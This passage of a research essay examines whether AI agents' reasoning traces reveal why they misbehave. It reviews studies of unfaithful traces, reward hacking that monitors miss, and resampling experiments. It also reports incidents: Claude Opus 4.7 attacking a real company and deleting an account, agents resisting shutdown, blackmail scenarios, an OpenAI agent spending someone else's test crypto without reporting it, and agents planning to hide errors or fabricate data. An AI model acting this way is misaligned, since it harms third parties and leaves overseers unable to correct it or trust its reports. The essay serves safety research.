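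Their most informative experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the plain question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ be the trace the model writes for the plain question, and $c_h$ the trace it writes when it sees the hint. $p_h$ is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions, the direct and indirect effects are:

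$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$$

$$\text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

To measure the direct effect, the researchers add the hint but keep the old trace. To measure the indirect effect, they leave out the hint but insert the trace the model wrote after seeing it. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.10 at baseline, 0.30 with the hint and the old trace, and 0.45 with the plain question and the new trace. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so much of the hint's influence can reach the answer through a trace that never mentions the hint. If the trace only rationalised an answer the model had already settled on, the indirect effect should be close to zero.

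For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for every small model and dataset that Zaman and Srivastava tested. The direct route mostly dominated when metadata in the prompt stated the answer outright, which fits post-hoc rationalisation, but the indirect route did when black squares marked the answer. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the traces made the hinted answer less likely under the metadata hint.

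This is good evidence that a trace can affect the answer even when it leaves something out. But a non-zero indirect effect is fairly easy to get, because models sometimes state their answer inside the trace. A trace that ends by naming option C will probably raise the probability of C even if the argument before it had no effect.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that traces often omit the hint because they are incomplete, and that sampling more traces will produce one that mentions it. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ hint-driven traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 at 16 traces for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the metadata and black-square hints, more samples hardly raised it.

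A figure of 0.9 is compatible with a model that rarely mentions the hint in any single trace. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 0.89. An investigator normally has only one trace of the run in which the agent misbehaved. Resampling might recover the missing reason, but only for someone who can run the same model again from the same point. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the judge model they used to detect mentions was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. When they repeated their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, their findings held.

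An influence that shapes an agent's written reasoning without being mentioned there can be as misleading about motive as one that bypasses the reasoning. Suppose an agent writes that a test is outdated, and this remark helps lead it to edit the test, but it wrote the remark only because it had seen in the scoring code that a rewritten check would pass. A developer who took the remark at face value would update the test, and the agent might then find something else wrong with the new one.

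### The best case for distrusting the trace

Much of the evidence that Barez and colleagues collect consists of omissions, so it is open to the objection above. Their most convincing example is different because researchers looked inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and the final result to 4. When the researchers examined the model's internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that value leads to 4. The trace gave the wrong direction for the reasoning, and adding more detail in the same style would not have corrected this.

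Barez and colleagues distinguish traces that rationalise a planted answer, which they call "actively misleading", from those that are merely "lossy". When asked how it had added 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits in the ordinary way, though internally it had also combined something like a lookup table with an estimate of the total. Barez and colleagues consider a trace that hides such a shortcut still useful if someone validates it.

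Someone with only the text of the trigonometry answer would see the same orderly steps whether the model had calculated forwards or backwards. So even if most traces are faithful, a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether a given one is. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is a dangerous risk. That seems a fair answer when people rely on single traces, as many do. Of the 1,000 recent papers they classified, 217 used the trace as a working account of what the model had computed or based a safety claim on it.

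The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It recommends that researchers verify traces before treating them as explanations, and it supports continuing to use them for monitoring. The internal evidence covers a small number of hand-analysed cases, so it shows that backwards reasoning happens but not how common it is.

### Agents that cheat without comment

Multiple-choice hints are artificial, but in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on agents that had cheated without anyone prompting them to. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests that, like ExploitGym, require a model to retrieve a hidden flag by breaking into a computer system, in this case a simulated one. The model is supposed to hack, but each task has a scope and rules. AISI counted it as cheating when a model left that scope or broke a rule to reach the flag by an unintended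 route.

A second model read the full record of each run, both reasoning and actions, and labelled any attempt to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples people had found by hand. Every model in the analysis attempted to cheat at least sometimes. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

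AISI found that models often did not reason about the cheating action at all in their traces. It left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. In some of the traces that did discuss the action, the model considered whether it would count as cheating and then went ahead. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable substitute for reading their traces.

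The share of silent cases may be higher than AISI's sample suggests, because AISI's monitor, like OpenAI's, read the reasoning and may have missed cheats the model didn't mention there. AISI describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that AISI classified as cheating. The model uses adaptive reasoning, so it decides at each action how much to write, if anything. In a run of 200 actions, for example, it might write reasoning before 40 of them. If the forbidden step is a web search that looks much like the earlier ones, the model may treat it as routine and run it without writing any reasoning, which leaves no stated reason for the action an investigator most needs to understand.

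We can infer little about an agent's motive from its silence before a workaround. The agent may have seen nothing wrong with searching for solutions, or training may have made such searches a habit. It may also have settled on the plan 30 actions earlier, in which case the reason could still be in the record. The silence shouldn't count as evidence that the model hid something, because a model that writes before only a fifth of its actions will leave most of its innocent ones unexplained too.

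### Cutting the reasoning short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to look for unstated reward hacking without relying on the content of the trace. The method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), is based on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than solving the task. A model that exploits one should therefore be able to get its reward early in its reasoning, however long the full trace is.

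The researchers cut a finished trace at several points, add the markers that force the model to answer immediately, and estimate the average reward at each cut. Suppose they keep 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of a trace. A model that solves the problem might get rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, while a model that copies a leaked answer might get 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of these rewards, which is roughly their average. The first model scores about 0.34 and the second about 0.96, though both earn the full reward with the complete trace.

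To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained small models on maths and coding problems with planted loopholes. In one maths version, the correct answer appeared in front of each problem, disguised as a problem number. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters solved 75.2% of the problems when this number was correct, 19.6% when there was none and 1.3% when it was wrong. A model trained without the loophole scored between 27 and 28% in all three conditions. The first model was plainly copying the number, but it didn't write that it was.

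One of its traces concerns how many irregular triangles can be formed from the vertices of a cube. The model calculated −20 and wrote that this was clearly incorrect. It then wrote that it had re-evaluated the problem and gave 24, which was also the problem number. When the researchers cut the trace short near its start, the model already answered 24. The supposed correction only made the written working match an answer the model could already give near the start.

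Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors that read the trace, using the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct (1 is perfect). On the disguised answers, the monitor scored 0.52 to 0.76, depending on the model, and TRACE scored 0.88 to 0.96. For code, they put the solution in the prompt and told the model not to cheat, and to say so if it did. The monitor scored 0.16 and 0.05 on the two models they tested, while TRACE scored 0.65 and 0.59.

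These monitors were open models much weaker than the best current ones, so the gap may be a different size today. A high TRACE score is also ambiguous, because a model that finds a problem easy or has memorised its solution can get the reward early without exploiting anything. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each score with the model's average before training, assuming that it wasn't hacking then. They tested the method on problems with a single final answer, and it would be harder to apply to an agent whose reward depends on a long series of edits and commands.

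TRACE also works only when the model writes reasoning that can be cut short. In another coding environment, the scorer accepted any program that contained the word "else". The smallest model learned to exploit this without writing any reasoning, so neither TRACE nor the monitor had anything to examine. An adaptive model that writes nothing before a forbidden command poses the same problem.

### When the reasoning has to be written

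The results so far seem to conflict with those from OpenAI's coding agents, which almost always wrote something that revealed their cheating. Part of the explanation may be what Korbak and colleagues call necessity, which applies only to acts that take long reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind also argued in 2025 that traces are most informative for such acts, as did METR in a parallel study.

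METR measured whether models need written reasoning to use a clue. It showed a model only the clue and told it to answer at once, with no written reasoning. METR called the clue trivial if the model was at least 99% likely to get the answer, and said it required a trace if the likelihood was 1% or less. Three hints from Anthropic's tests (the expert's opinion, the metadata and the leaked grading code) were trivial for every model METR tried. The standard hint test therefore measures how openly models report using a hint in the cases where they least need to write anything.

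When the clues required written reasoning, however, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which the trace might have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their use of clues and couldn't overturn this result. METR's standard is deliberately lenient, since a trace passes if it shows the main steps, even if it gives a false account of where they came from.

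Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether written steps constrain the answer. They took traces that led to correct answers, planted an error in one step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. With the same kind of numerical error on hard multistep arithmetic, the figure was 64.5%. The written steps had little effect on the answer when the task was easy for the model, and much more when it was hard.

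This supports the argument from necessity, at least for the small models that Jia and Mu studied. Their further claim that the trace "carries no signal" on easy tasks is too strong. METR's detector caught 99% of clue use on average even when the clue was trivial, and OpenAI's agents often announced a hack that took one line of code. Models often write things down through propensity, even when they don't need to. For hard tasks, *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that showing a model relies on its trace doesn't guarantee that the trace includes everything relevant.

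Many workarounds are easy. In another of Wang and colleagues' maths environments, the scorer accepted any negative number, and the trained model worked through a problem normally, reached 115,200 and answered −115,200 without comment. Making a program exit before its tests run or raising a time limit is almost as easy. METR accepts that simple behaviours may leave no sign in the trace, but it expects many reward hacks to involve code complicated enough to need planning. Decompiling a leftover solution or slowing down a scorer's clock would probably need planning. So would an attempt that AISI describes, in which a model facing an accidentally impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

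Even a complicated workaround may not need much reasoning at the time. METR makes an exception for patterns that training has deeply reinforced, and an agent that has exploited the same kind of scorer thousands of times may no longer have to work out how. A stronger agent will also find more workarounds easy. And an agent can keep intermediate results outside its trace. It can run a command, read the output and choose the next command from that, so a long break-in can consist of many small steps, none of which requires a written explanation. The log of commands would then show the break-in but might not show the reason for it.

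The argument from necessity also applies mostly to how an agent carries out a workaround. An agent may have to write a page of reasoning to find out how the scorer reads the clock, because each step depends on the one before, but it can prefer a passing score to an honest failure without writing anything. A trace that sets out the whole procedure would meet METR's lenient standard even if it never mentions why the agent wanted the clock to run slow.

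## Changing the reason to see whether the act changes

Experimenters can test whether a stated reason explains an act by changing the reason and running the agent again. They cut a recorded run just before the act, make the change, and let the model continue from there many times. Researchers call this resampling.

### Editing the trace and editing the situation

Consider again the agent that rewrites a failing test and states that the test is outdated. An experimenter can make a trace edit, deleting that sentence and leaving everything else unchanged, to see whether the sentence affects what the agent does. Or the experimenter can instead make a situation edit, changing the project's history to date the test to last week. This makes the cited fact false and shows whether the agent's action depends on it.

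Let $s$ be the situation as the agent found it, and $s'$ the situation with the cited fact changed. Let $c$ be the trace with the stated reason, and $c'$ the same trace without it. Each experiment measures a difference between two probabilities of the act:

$$\Delta_{\text{trace}} = P(\text{act} \mid s, c) - P(\text{act} \mid s, c')$$

$$\Delta_{\text{situation}} = P(\text{act} \mid s) - P(\text{act} \mid s')$$

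After a situation edit, the model has to write its reason from scratch, because a trace that already calls the test outdated would contradict the new facts.

One difference can be large while the other is small. Suppose the agent rewrites the test in 80% of runs, in 78% when we delete the sentence calling the test outdated, and in 30% when we make the test recent. Then $\Delta_{\text{trace}}$ is 0.02 and $\Delta_{\text{situation}}$ is 0.50. The agent's stated reason is correct because it responds to the age of the test, though writing the reason down has almost no effect. If the rates are instead 30% without the sentence and 78% with a recent test, the agent calls the test outdated whether or not it is, and writing this makes it more likely to rewrite the test.

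The candidate motives for the rewritten test predict different results:

| Candidate motive | Change to the situation that should reduce the edits | Change that should make little difference | Sentence that should reduce them if we write it into the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | An accepted way to report failure and close the job | Hidden tests that decide the score | "I can report this failure and stop." |
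| Getting the score | Hidden tests that decide the score | A way to report failure that earns nothing | "Editing this test won't raise my score." |
| Believing that the step is allowed | A plain prohibition | Proof that real users depend on the code | "I don't have permission to edit tests." |
| Misreading an instruction | A clear restatement of the request | A larger reward for a pass | "The user wants me to repair the function." |
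| A trained habit | A task that looks unlike the training tasks | New stakes or new wording | Probably none |
| A further goal | A pass that no longer serves the goal | An accepted way to report failure | "A pass won't get this code into the product." |

If an agent stops using a workaround once it is prohibited, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the agent hadn't known better, because an agent that knew better but obeys explicit orders should stop too. We learn more when the agent uses the workaround anyway, as o3 did despite METR's prohibition.

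### The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked

Anthropic used situation edits in 2026 to investigate why one of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company. The model's task, a capture-the-flag exercise, was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope.

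Opus 4.7 attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched for anything else the company owned and came across a real business with a nearly identical name. It downloaded users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. It stopped when the business's server no longer responded. In three other runs of the same exercise, the agent mistook the same business for the target.

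Opus 4.7 remarked that it had found a real website, and later that the 433 users on its list were real. It did not write that the business was fake. Its stated reason for the attack was that the site belonged to the exercise, because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. If this reason explains the attack, more proof that the business is real should make no difference, but a sign that the business is off limits should stop the model.

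Anthropic edited the transcript accordingly and let the model continue. One edit added a domain registration record showing that the business had existed for years. Another added a banner to the output of the company's system, stating that access was not permitted. A third added a note in the user's turn that prohibited access outright.

| Version of the transcript | Only read pages or data | Wrote data, tried to bypass a login or scanned | Any action against the company |
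|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Proof that the company is real | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Banner denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So $\Delta_{\text{situation}}$ is about 0.02 for the proof of reality, 0.46 for the banner and 0.69 for the operator's note. Whether Opus 4.7 attacked depended on whether it thought it had permission, and a belief that the target was unreal had no visible effect. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, attacked real systems in a similar exercise while writing that they were simulated.

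The samples were probably small. Every percentage in the table fits 48 re-runs per version, and if that is right, the proof that the site was real could have lowered the true rate by as much as 20 points without the experiment showing it. The banner's effect is too large for chance to explain. Opus 4.7 had already called the site real, so the registration record gave it no new information, and Anthropic expected no effect. Making the company look fictional would be a harder test of whether it mattered that the site was real.

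Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at various points to ask the model about its situation. The model answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether it was dealing with a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. Otherwise it was unsure. When it had to divide its confidence between three descriptions of the system, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Going ahead with about a one-in-four chance, by its own estimate, of attacking an unconnected company was reckless even if it sincerely thought it probably had permission.

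The model also gave up the belief after a single follow-up question. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission. In one exchange, it first put the probability that it was authorised at 95%. One question later, it wrote that it should have stopped on reaching a real production system, and it listed the account deletion among the things it shouldn't have done. Without being asked, it rarely raised the issue, questioning ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time in re-runs of key moments.

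I therefore hesitate to say that Opus 4.7 acted because it believed it had permission, if that implies it had considered whether it did. An agent that goes ahead with anything nobody has forbidden would produce much the same numbers, and might also answer yes when first asked whether it was authorised. An experimenter could tell the two apart by removing the grounds the model cited without adding a prohibition, for example by renaming the real company. An agent that had inferred permission from the company's name should then mostly leave the company alone, while one that never considers permission should carry on, provided it still thinks the name it needs might be there.

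### Deleted reasons that come back

Trace edits look easier because they only require deleting or replacing a sentence, but a flawed edit can make an important sentence look irrelevant. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Thought Branches*, using a blackmail scenario adapted from Anthropic's research. An AI assistant called Alex learns from a company's emails that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, plans to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their traces can include sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

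To test whether such a model blackmails Johnson in order to survive, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four openly available reasoning models. They cut each trace before every sentence in turn and had the model write 100 new continuations from each cut. A judge model sorted the continuations into six outcomes, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown.

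They avoided writing the replacement sentences themselves because a model may ignore or overwrite text it would never have produced. In a separate experiment, they measured how much this matters by inserting sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into traces about blackmail and whistleblowing. These sentences were handwritten or came from a different model or from the same model in another context. For comparison, they had the model generate many candidates at the point of insertion and kept the ones with the intended meaning.

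The sentences from elsewhere hardly changed the outcome. The ones the model generated on the spot had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing. A researcher who used only handwritten edits would have concluded that doubts in the trace have little influence on these models.

Part of this difference may arise because a doubt the model produces in context can refer to details of the case or hint at another plan, whereas a handwritten doubt tends to be generic. The immediate reactions also differed less than the outcomes. In the blackmail traces, the model shifted its plan right after 67.4% of the resampled sentences and 64.7% of the handwritten ones, though it ignored the handwritten ones about twice as often.

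A deleted reason can also reappear in other words. Suppose we remove the sentence in which the model decides to email Johnson about the affair. It writes something else, and four sentences later it has the same idea again. The blackmail rate barely changes, but only because the deletion didn't last. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again each time a similar sentence turned up, and counted how many rounds it took until the content stayed away. They call this number the sentence's resilience. They then measured importance only in the runs where the content never returned:

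$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

$S_i$ is the sentence under test, $T_j$ are the sentences of the new trace, and $A$ and $A'$ are the outcomes with and without the sentence. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. It replaces $\Delta_{\text{trace}}$ here because there are six possible outcomes.

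Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove in all four models, taking about one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, a fall in blackmail from 60% to 57% would give an importance of about 0.002. Sentences in which the model formed its plan were more important. On a simpler measure, which allowed the removed content to return later, every kind of sentence had been about equally important.

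Macar and colleagues suggest that the remarks about survival are closer to post-hoc rationalisations than to causes. They also stress that this is a null finding about text, and that the network might represent something that never appears in the trace. The test is also limited because deleting the sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, along with an instruction to analyse what the situation implies for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model could still respond to the threat without writing about survival. Testing whether the threat matters requires a situation edit, in which nobody plans to wipe the assistant.

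The same researchers found that a sentence can predict a decision almost perfectly but barely affect it. They had a small model decide which job applicants to interview. For each sentence in its reasoning, they compared the probability of a yes just before the sentence with the probability just after it. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time, but its effect was minuscule because the earlier text had already determined the answer. An agent's announcement that it will now edit the test may often have similarly little effect on whether it does so.

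Single-sentence edits can also miss an influence that is spread across the whole trace. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which a model had followed a professor's hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers at each length. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, and no single sentence accounted for the rise. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests it reconsidered less. If a coding agent's wish to pass works the same way, deleting any one sentence from its trace will change little, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the reasoning had no effect.

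### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Situation edits have weakened another claim about self-preservation. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some reasoning models disabled shutdown scripts to keep operating, even when explicitly instructed not to. In the test, a model works through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it receives a message that its next request will trigger a shutdown, so it can't finish the problems if it complies.

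Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1,000 times per version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem straight away. If the model looked around the file system before doing so, the run counted as a failure, so their resistance figures include behaviour much milder than sabotage.

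| Version of the test | Runs that complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown message and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown above all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

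OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. These results count against self-preservation as the main motive, because a model that acted to survive should still resist after finishing its maths. They fit the reason Gemini gave whenever it failed to comply in the version with a warning, which was that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. Removing the conflict between the task and the shutdown removed the resistance, so in this case the experiment supported the reason Gemini gave.

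In 89% of the failures in that version, Gemini's traces included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. This suggests another explanation, that Gemini may have misread what the user wanted and taken dealing with the shutdown script to be the real puzzle.

Palisade's own follow-up gave a different result. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that resistance persisted after Palisade clarified its instructions, and Palisade therefore thinks ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts and confirmed that they worked less well than its own, which its researchers took as more evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on wording. That is a fair reading, but it also means that their success with one wording doesn't show that any clear instruction would work.

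The two groups disagree less about the motive than the headlines suggest. In an update quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade says the most likely explanation is that some models learn in training "to prioritize completing 'tasks' over carefully following instructions". Google DeepMind also attributes the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete the task. They still disagree about whether the models were confused about which instruction took precedence or understood it and put the task first anyway. Traces could help, because if a model writes that shutdown takes precedence and then disables the script, ambiguity is no longer a good explanation.

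Google DeepMind's result also cannot rule out a weak preference for survival, as its researchers acknowledge. Compliance was already at 100% when they added the threat to wipe the model, so the threat could have shown an effect only if it was strong enough to override a clear order. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative, because even a weak preference might have lowered the rate there. Palisade, by contrast, did find an effect, and according to CleanTechnica, models were far more likely to disobey when told that they would never run again.

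According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade suggested that such dramatic wording leads models to infer they are in a fictional situation. It also reports that the models still resisted when the instructions made clear that only their computer environment would be turned off. A motive to survive doesn't easily explain that resistance, since nothing threatened the models.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post disputed its interpretation, arguing that the model did work out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and that the clearer instruction only shows that it gives more weight to orders for now. One of the researchers replied that this explains why a model would stay on to finish a particular task, and that the results don't require a general tendency to preserve itself. The researcher would worry much less about a model that reliably obeys a rule putting shutdown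 first, but the commenter doubts that developers can write such a rule for every harmful shortcut. I think the researcher is right about what the experiment shows, and the commenter's doubt is about a different question, whether instructions will keep working as models improve.

### Twelve features of the situation

Palisade has since written that behavioural studies mostly produce existence proofs, which show that a model can do something but reveal little about when and why. To learn that, researchers need to vary many features of a situation at once. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this at AISI in *Propensity Inference*, using 23 models, 11 test environments and more than 600,000 runs. They counted "unsanctioned" behaviour, in which a model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. In one environment, an assistant chooses which messages to show a chief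 executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of these environments. Six are strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent working out how best to reach its goals. They include whether the model has a stated goal, whether that goal conflicts with what people want, whether someone threatens to replace the model, and whether the forbidden act would succeed. The other six include instructions to act independently, instructions not to do things people would disapprove of, the date, and irrelevant filler text.

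They set the features at random and independently of one another, then fitted a logistic regression to the results:

$$P(\text{unsanctioned act}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b - c_1(F_1) - \dots - c_{12}(F_{12})\big)}$$

Here $b$ is a baseline for the model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is how much the setting of feature $i$ raises or lowers the log-odds. The researchers prefer odds to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. On this scale, the banner that lowered Opus 4.7's rate from about 69% to 23% cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about seven, from 2.2 to 0.3. The proof that the company was real cut them only from 2.2 to 2.0.

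Four features had the largest effects: a stated goal, a goal conflict, an instruction against misaligned behaviour, and an instruction about acting independently. A threat to the AI was not among them. Some of the environments come from the same line of research as the blackmail scenario, so this result from editing situations gives some support to what Macar and colleagues found by editing traces. But it is an average over many models and mostly mild misbehaviour, and it can't show whether a threat mattered in any particular run.

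Overall, the strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. The importance of the strategic features didn't change with model capability, although more capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflicts. Explaining every workaround as a calculated step toward a goal would therefore leave out about half of what influenced these models.

The study also addresses a statistical bias that affects most experiments of this kind. The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. If someone does this with a scenario that contains a threat, stops when the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat, the rate of misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect. This is because they chose every other detail to produce misbehaviour in combination with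 the threat. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their modifications on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

Studying a transcript chosen because the agent misbehaved in it raises a similar problem, since almost any change to it might lower the rate of misbehavior. For Opus 4.7, the registration record is a check on this. It was also inserted text, but the attacks continued at nearly the same rate, so the banner probably did not work merely by disturbing the transcript.

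### Unnatural edits and inherited misconduct

When an edit to a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, the result is hard to interpret if the edited text looks out of place. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously write some of the false steps they planted in traces. After such an edit, a model may continue as if the step weren't there, or it may correct the error. Both lead to the original answer, but in the second case the model used the text. It can be hard to tell which happened. Depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions, their judge model classed between 4% and 89% of these continuations as ignoring the step.

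Situation edits can be unconvincing too. A model that reads a prohibition in the middle of an exercise may suspect a test, and a banner that denies access may also suggest that someone is watching. When Anthropic let a resampled run continue for several turns, another Claude model had to invent the output of each command, which may not have resembled the output of the real systems. Anthropic says it trusts resampling less than traces and answers to questions, because resampling results are sensitive to details of the set-up. I give that ranking less weight for questions of motive, since a trace and an answer can both be wrong in the same way about why the model acted. Anthropic does have more confidence in comparisons between versions than in absolute rates, and the case for permission as Opus 4.7's motive depends on such a comparison.

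A run resumed halfway also starts with a record of everything the agent has already done. If the transcript contains 50 aggressive steps, the model may take another just to continue the pattern, whatever its original reason was. Restarting from the beginning would avoid this, but the runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours, and a new run might never come across the same company.

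Giving the inherited text to other models is one way to estimate its influence. Anthropic did this at the point where Opus 4.7 first discovered the company. Opus 4.7 held back in about 17% of re-runs, Claude Opus 5 in about half, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 82%. The earlier steps evidently didn't make the attack inevitable, though a model may be less inclined to continue another model's plan than its own.

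Inherited steps can also weaken an instruction. When Anthropic inserted a reminder about scope into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped in 90% of re-runs if the reminder came last and in 40% if three of its own turns followed. Anthropic saw the same pattern with Opus 4.7. The operator's prohibition reduced its attacks to zero, but that result may overstate how well a rule in the original prompt would have worked, because the rule would have been about 1,800 actions old by the time the model found the real company.

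## What agents say afterwards and what their activations show

Investigators often can't run an agent again. OpenAI had deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack, for example, and most customers have no way to resume a run from the middle. But investigators can still compare the trace with other evidence about the same act. The agent usually sends its user a report when it finishes, anyone with access to it can ask it what it did, and the company that runs the model can read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works.

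### The report to the user

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family that was still in training, spent test cryptocurrency from an account that wasn't its own. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* quotes its assignment, which was to update a trading program and replace placeholder addresses with working contracts (small programs that run on a blockchain). The contracts had to go on Sepolia, a network for testing Ethereum software, where publishing a contract requires a fee in Sepolia's own tokens, which have no value elsewhere. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had not supplied a funded wallet or given the model permission to spend funds it found for itself.

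The agent first tried faucets, which are services that hand out free test tokens, and got nothing. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes how the agent then wrote a script that derived accounts from publicly known recovery phrases, which are lists of words that give whoever has them control of an account. The script produced 362 addresses, and one held enough for the fee.

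The agent next noted that the key was public and that anyone could steal the funds, and wrote, "We can deploy!" It raised the ethical question only afterwards, asking, "But using public known key/funds ethically?" It answered that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the tokens worthless, and concluded, "Fine." It then spent the tokens and finished the job. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes OpenAI's finding that the final response did not disclose how the agent had found the account or that it had spent the balance. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later.

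The agent was ready to deploy before it raised the ethical question, which is some evidence that its answer was a post-hoc rationale. Both of its arguments are about harm, not whether the account holder had agreed. OpenAI concludes that a model can substitute its own judgement about likely harm for the owner's permission. That description seems right, but it doesn't establish whether the judgement affected what the agent did. The agent's remark about value is a fairly good account of why it went ahead if it would have left tokens worth real money alone, but it explains nothing if it would have spent those too. Since the agent was in training, a finished deployment presumably earned it reward, so we can't tell whether it was trying to finish the task or to get the reward.

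The missing sentence in the report does not by itself show a cover-up. Engadget writes that the agent hid the act, but OpenAI's statement describes only what the response left out. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent had already justified the step to itself and saw nothing left to explain. A report also leaves out most of what happens in a long run. The omission would be much stronger evidence of concealment if the user had asked for a list of every account the agent used, or if the agent had written in its trace that it would leave this one out.

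OpenAI has found agents writing that kind of instruction. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour. One report, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, concerns the summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote during long runs for its own later use. An agent that had failed to find historical data proposed in its summary to invent plausible values and tell the user only if asked. Another noticed that the versions of its sources didn't match their labels, and instructed its continuation not to mention this. OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

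These omissions were evidently deliberate, in that the agent planned them in writing. Other reports are false rather than incomplete. In another of the six incidents, a model couldn't retrieve some revenue figures, so it made them up and claimed they came from the website the user had named.

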